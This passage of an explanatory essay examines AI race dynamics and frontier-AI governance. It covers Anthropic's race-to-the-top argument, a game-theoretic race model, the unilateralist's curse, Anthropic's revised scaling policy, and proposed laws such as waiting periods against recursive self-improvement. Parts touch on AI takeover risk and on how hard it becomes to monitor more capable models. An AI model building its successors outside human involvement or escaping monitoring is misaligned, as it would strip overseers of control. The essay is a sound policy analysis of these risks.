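A moratorium as narrow as Berg's would require less of AI developers than a broader pause. In late July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic halted some of their riskiest tests within days of each other, without any agreement. They could have turned these halts into a shared rule that no developer runs cyberattack tests on computers physically connected to the internet until outside inspectors have approved the containment. Only a few companies run such tests on frontier models, and all of them could keep training and selling models in the meantime. The tests would be somewhat less realistic, and the inspectors would need to catch violations,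 since Anthropic's January break-in went unnoticed until August.

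## The argument that others will build it anyway

A rule that every developer accepts would keep cautious companies from falling behind their competitors. Without one, many developers who think AI is dangerous have built it anyway because they expect others to build it if they don't.

Anthropic has developed this argument most fully. In a November 2026 essay, Amodei assumes that a sizable number of companies and countries can build powerful AI. He argues that a careful company would not stop the others by staying out, but by joining them it can study the most capable models, publish its safety methods, and show rivals and governments that precautions are practical. He also thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

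Amodei hopes for what he calls a "race to the top," which works partly through hiring. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks her to tell the companies she turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Rivals do seem to copy each other. Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar ones.

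Safety researchers also need capable models to study. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that time could not yet deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any significant degree. He compares studying them to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Researchers can learn much more from today's models, so he thinks an extra year or two would now be very valuable.

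### When joining the race reduces the risk

Suppose that without the careful company, there is a 20 percent chance that AI causes a catastrophe. The careful company would have a 40 percent chance of finishing first, and its own system would carry a risk of only 10 percent. If it joins, the overall risk is

(0.4 × 10%) + (0.6 × 20%) = 16%.

But another competitor may also make everyone hurry. Joining helps only if the extra hurry adds less than four percentage points to the total risk. If it raised each company's risk by a quarter, to 12.5 and 25 percent, the total risk would be 20 percent, the same as if the company had not joined.

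Amodei accepts that "being ahead also accelerates the field," but he thinks Anthropic's record supports its strategy. Nobody can check this directly, because nobody can observe a world without Anthropic. The blogger thezvi objects that Anthropic leads others into two races, one toward safer practices and one toward superintelligence. Amodei also concedes that a company can set an example without being the leader, though less effectively. If so, Anthropic could stay slightly behind the frontier and keep much of its influence as an example while accelerating the field less.

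Another problem with the argument is that every developer can use it. In a 2015 email that later became public in a lawsuit, Sam Altman told Elon Musk that people would almost certainly develop AI whatever anyone did, and that it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. They helped found OpenAI that year. Amodei and several colleagues later left OpenAI and founded Anthropic, partly because they wanted to put more weight on safety. In 2023 Musk started xAI and said its approach would be safer than his rivals'. These founders may have been right about the existing companies, but they also gave those companies more competitors.

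### The Manhattan Project after Germany dropped out

The Manhattan Project is a useful test of this argument because historians now know what Germany, the feared rival, was doing. In 1939, physicists had good reason to worry about a German bomb. Chemists in Berlin had discovered fission a few months earlier, and Germany still had the physicist Werner Heisenberg. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist working in Liverpool, disliked the idea of an atomic bomb but hoped that Hitler would not dare to use one if the Allies had one too. He joined the project at Los Alamos in early 1944.

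By then Germany was no longer a serious competitor. It had given up in 1942 on building a bomb in time for the war. American investigators following the Allied armies found evidence of this in papers they captured in Strasbourg in November 1944.

Late in 1944, Rotblat heard that the Germans had given up trying to build a bomb. He asked to leave the Manhattan Project and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Historians often describe him as the only scientist who left the project on moral grounds. He spent much of his life campaigning against nuclear weapons and shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

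In a 1985 essay, Rotblat tried to explain why his colleagues had stayed. He thought the most common reason was curiosity, with scientists wanting to find out whether the bomb would work before debating how to use it. Some hoped it would save American lives in the war against Japan, and others feared for their careers. Rotblat had agreed not to tell them why he was leaving, so his departure gave them little reason to reconsider.

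The Manhattan Project began as a response to the threat of a German bomb, but Germany surrendered in May 1945, about ten weeks before the Trinity test. Oppenheimer later testified that Los Alamos never worked harder than it did after the surrender. In July, about 70 scientists in Chicago signed a petition against using the bomb on Japan without first giving it a chance to surrender, but by then the bomb was nearly finished. Its use on Hiroshima helped prompt Stalin to turn a small Soviet program into a crash effort, which produced a bomb in 1949.

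Ending the war with Japan may have been a good reason to continue, but it was not the reason most of the scientists had joined. A developer that justifies its work by the threat from rivals should therefore say in advance what news about them would make it slow down, and keep checking for it.

AI companies have better evidence that their rivals are real than the physicists had in 1944, because those rivals keep releasing new models. It is harder to know whether a rival would slow down if others did. When Amodei called for slower progress in September 2026, Altman agreed and said OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks, according to *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express. A company that assumes its rivals will never slow down could miss a chance like this to agree on a slower pace.

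### Why a close race is dangerous

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman asked how careful teams would be if each wanted to build the first transformative AI. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes their model. Each team has a capability *c*, which measures how fast it could work without precautions, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so

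score = *c* − *s*.

The team with the highest score wins. The chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety, and a disaster leaves every team with nothing.

Suppose team A has a capability of 0.8 and team B has 0.6. Both know this, and both think losing is as bad as a disaster. If A chose a safety level of 0.5, its score (capability minus safety) would be 0.3, and B could win by choosing any safety level below 0.3. So A lowers its safety to 0.2. Its score is then 0.6, which B can't beat even by taking no precautions. A wins, with an 80 percent chance of disaster. When losing is this bad, the leader can't choose a safety level higher than its lead in capability without risking defeat.

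Adding teams makes the danger worse, because the best two are then likely to be closer together. If capabilities fall at random between 0 and 1, the leader of *n* teams is ahead by 1/(*n* + 1) on average. Its average safety is the same number, which gives the last column of this table:

| Number of teams | Average risk if no team knows any team's capability | Average risk if every team knows them all |
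|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |
| 10 | 90% | 91% |

The table also shows the model's most surprising result, that knowing more about the race raises the danger. A team that doesn't know where it stands might be well ahead, and because winning is worth nothing if a disaster follows, it has some reason to be careful. Once everyone can see that the race is close, the leader has to give up most of its precautions. With two teams, there is a 1 in 4 chance that the lead is greater than 0.5, in which case knowing this makes the leader safer, but closer races are more common.

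These percentages come from an extreme case and aren't forecasts. The risk is lower if losing bothers the teams less. Suppose each team thinks a safe world in which the other wins is half as good as winning. A can then choose a safety level of 0.4, which cuts the risk from 80 to 60 percent. B could still win, but only with a level below 0.2, and it would rather lose to a fairly careful rival than win that recklessly. A windfall clause, in which developers promise in advance to give away much of any enormous profits, works similarly because the winner gains less over everyone else.

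Real developers also differ from the teams in the model. Some safety work improves a product, because customers want an AI system that follows instructions. And a developer may misjudge the danger, which the teams in the model never do.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the winner gains a large advantage and a disaster would harm everyone. Under those conditions, a company does not wait longer when a mistake would do more harm, although economists usually expect it to. Suppose a rival is certain to launch a system with a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, and the company's own system would be just as dangerous. If only the first system launched could cause the disaster, the company faces a 10 percent risk whether or not it waits, so it might as well try to win. This reasoning fails if the company's restraint would make the rival more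 careful, or if launching both systems is riskier than launching one.

### When the most optimistic developer decides

Developers could take too many risks even if none of them cared about winning. Suppose five well-meaning companies each consider the same dangerous step, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one goes ahead is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%.

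If ten companies decide independently and each has a 10 percent chance of going ahead, the chance that at least one does is 65 percent. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this problem the unilateralist's curse. When anyone can act alone, the most optimistic person effectively makes the decision. For example, most scientists working on heritable genome editing thought it was too early to try, but He Jiankui went ahead. Auctions have the same problem, because the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated what the item was worth.

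One remedy is for developers to decide together. If a majority of the five companies had to approve the step, at least three would have to make the same mistake, and the chance of that is less than 1 percent. A majority could also wrongly block a safe step, but if each company has a 10 percent chance of that mistake too, the chance of a majority making it is also less than 1 percent.

Both calculations assume that the companies make their mistakes independently, but companies often use similar methods and sometimes the same outside testers. If all five rely on one faulty test, they may all approve the step, and a vote won't help. A company can still learn from its rivals' decisions. If the other four have seen similar evidence and held back, it should consider whether it has missed something.

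### How Anthropic changed its promise to pause

In 2023, Anthropic promised in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy to make its safeguards stricter as its models became more capable. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's original commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with its own safety procedures.

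This promise was never quite unconditional, though many people took it that way. Williams and Freund point to a footnote that let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency," such as a reckless competitor about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic later broadened this exception to cover competitors without equivalent safeguards.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in February 2026, removed the commitment to pause. The main reason it gives is that if one developer paused while others moved ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the responsible one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

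In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three more reasons. First, its capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but it could not conclude from these tests that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available before they finished. Second, the US government had come to care more about competitiveness than safety. Third, a single company might be unable to build some future safeguards, such as protection of a model's weights from the most capable foreign intelligence services.

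Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could have forced the company to pause.

Anthropic now makes three promises about highly capable models that depend on its competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a significant lead | To delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead |
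| All its close competitors have strong safeguards | To match or exceed them, and to delay until it does |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that would cost Anthropic no more | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

These promises do not cover the most dangerous case, a close race against a careless rival. The first promise also closely resembles the leader's behavior in the race model, which is to spend its lead on safety and no more. One important difference is that Anthropic still promises to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, whatever its competitors do.

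In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who led work on the new version, defends the change. He notes that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. He accepts that people could easily get the impression that the company had bound itself.

Many people had relied on that impression, so in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi accuses Anthropic of breaking a promise. He still prefers an open change to a secret one. In a second post, he cites Peter Wildeford's view that Anthropic's experiment in governing itself has largely failed if the company doesn't follow the rules it recommends for the whole industry while it is ahead.

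Williams and Freund also worried at first that the change made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would use it as an excuse to weaken their own promises. A pause would also have been a credible warning, because the company would have had to give something up. On balance they came to support the change, since they doubted that Anthropic would have kept the old promise and thought it was better to be honest about that. They also valued its new reports on the risks of its models, although Anthropic still largely assesses itself.

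Events since February have weakened the claim that a developer can't slow down alone without falling behind. OpenAI and Anthropic each did so later in 2026 and stayed near the front. Those pauses were short, so they don't show that a company could wait a year, but a company could still promise to wait six weeks even if it can't promise to wait indefinitely.

### Proposed laws and shared standards

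If competition is the problem, the obvious remedy is a rule that applies to everyone. Amodei's November essay proposes five principles for a law covering companies at or near the frontier. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* set them out:

- A company would assess the risks whenever it starts training a new frontier model or using one internally, as well as when it releases one. It would also have to disclose serious incidents.
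- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and officials could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk was unacceptable.
- Independent evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's, much as supervisors do at some banks.
- A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successor, except for safety work. An agency could extend the wait.
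- Officials could stop a company from training or releasing a model that passed a capability threshold without matching safeguards. Amodei doesn't say where the thresholds should be.

He wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and he wants companies that obey the law to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. He says self-regulation isn't enough, because a single company that ignored the rules could endanger the public.

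The race model suggests why a legal minimum could reduce risk so much. Suppose the law required both teams in the first example to choose a safety level of at least 0.5. B's highest possible score would then be 0.1, so A could choose a safety level of 0.7 and still win. The risk of disaster would fall from 80 percent to 30 percent, because A would add its lead of 0.2 to a safety level of 0.5 instead of zero.

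The waiting period is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model builds its successor without human involvement. Suppose the first successor takes eight months to build, and each model halves the time needed to build the next. The later ones would take four months, two, one and so on, so every generation would arrive within 16 months. A 90-day wait would limit the company to about four generations a year and give people time to study each one. Anthropic is trying out a wait of only 14 days on its own models.

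OpenAI wants limits on superintelligence because it thinks people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond their understanding. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. To pass the first capability threshold, a developer would mainly have to show that people can still monitor its models, because OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable.

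The race model suggests a risk in OpenAI's decision to publish its progress in perplexity as a shared measure of ability. If companies learn from this measure that they are nearly level, they may cut their precautions. Publishing one more number probably has little effect, since companies can already test each other's products, but unreleased models are harder to compare. Developers could instead report their progress confidentially to embedded evaluators or a government agency. Officials could then enforce a threshold without telling each company how close its rivals are.

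Companies may need the government's help even to agree among themselves. Competition law generally bars rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, and in his September essay Amodei calls some useful forms of coordination "legally challenging."

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed a White House accord on what he calls "super intelligence." The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. It could still help if the auditors publish what they find, because a company that cheated would then risk its reputation.

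Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently ban AI that exceeds human abilities in most domains or could destroy or disempower humanity. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. According to the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, a company that broke the law would face a "corporate death penalty," and a person could go to prison for up to 20 years.

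In the race model, penalties like these would make winning much less attractive. A single department would also decide in place of several separate companies, which is a remedy for the unilateralist's curse. But like the signers of the 2023 letter, the department would have no agreed way to recognize a forbidden system before someone had finished building it.

The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that several current employees of AI companies support the bill, but that it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. The Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол* says Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027. Trump could still veto the bill, and Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes him saying of superintelligence, "We're going to encourage it,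 not rein it in."

### Critics of Amodei's plan

Some critics, including Andrew Yoon of the AI safety nonprofit CivAI, think Amodei's plan is too weak. Yoon considers the proposed waiting periods too short, and Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes him as saying that nothing in the plan "would stop AI progress from dramatically accelerating." The example of the waiting period partly supports him, since four generations in a year could still bring enormous changes if each was much more capable than the last.

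Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that officials can't safely judge models one by one, because nobody knows how to reliably predict what a future model might do. They fear that companies would carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval." Thezvi, who supports several of the principles, similarly worries that a company could get around a risk assessment requirement by writing a report that satisfied the law but revealed little. He also says that companies have not given outside evaluators all the access they promised.

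Other critics doubt that Anthropic will support a strong law when Congress considers one. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, calls Amodei's essay very good but says the company has backed only one federal bill, an industry draft from October. Common Dreams reports that the draft would have overridden certain state laws and let the government block a dangerous model only if it threatened imminent catastrophe. As a test, Bullock proposes writing the law Amodei describes and asking Anthropic whether it supports it.

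The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that a framework OpenAI published in June explains how federal law would override state law in far more detail than how a model's abilities would be measured or who would assess them. If Congress overrode state law before a system for assessing models existed, states would lose their powers to regulate AI and get little protection in return.

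Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes several opponents of regulation. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could shut it down. Le Pogam also expects the largest companies, which can afford many lawyers, to write the rules and keep others out. Mark Zuckerberg said companies should police themselves without needing anyone's permission or a cartel.

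These are real dangers, and the history of leaded gasoline shows how much influence an industry can gain over the people who oversee it. Amodei's plan would exempt smaller companies, which addresses part of Le Pogam's complaint, but a small company that caught up with the leaders would then have to meet rules those leaders had helped to write. Courts could review decisions to block a model, and Congress could require the agency to publish its reasons. Self-policing avoids giving officials so much power, but it does not solve the unilateralist's curse.

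David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, says that if Amodei really believes frontier AI could end humanity, he should not be running Anthropic. Amodei would presumably answer that the danger would remain if he left. Rotblat's departure lends this some support, since Los Alamos finished the bomb without him. But Rotblat was one physicist among many, while the head of a leading AI company can delay a model, as Amodei did in November.

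American laws also can't bind Chinese developers. Amodei would combine his plan with controls on exports of advanced chips to China. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that trying to win such a race isn't in a country's own interest, even on many of the assumptions used to justify it, and that cooperation is better. The two approaches are partly compatible, since the United States and China agreed in September to set up a hotline for AI incidents. If each 90-day wait delayed American companies by the full 90 days and Chinese developers didn't wait, two waits would use up a six-month lead. A waiting period for every new generation would therefore eventually need a longer lead or China's agreement.
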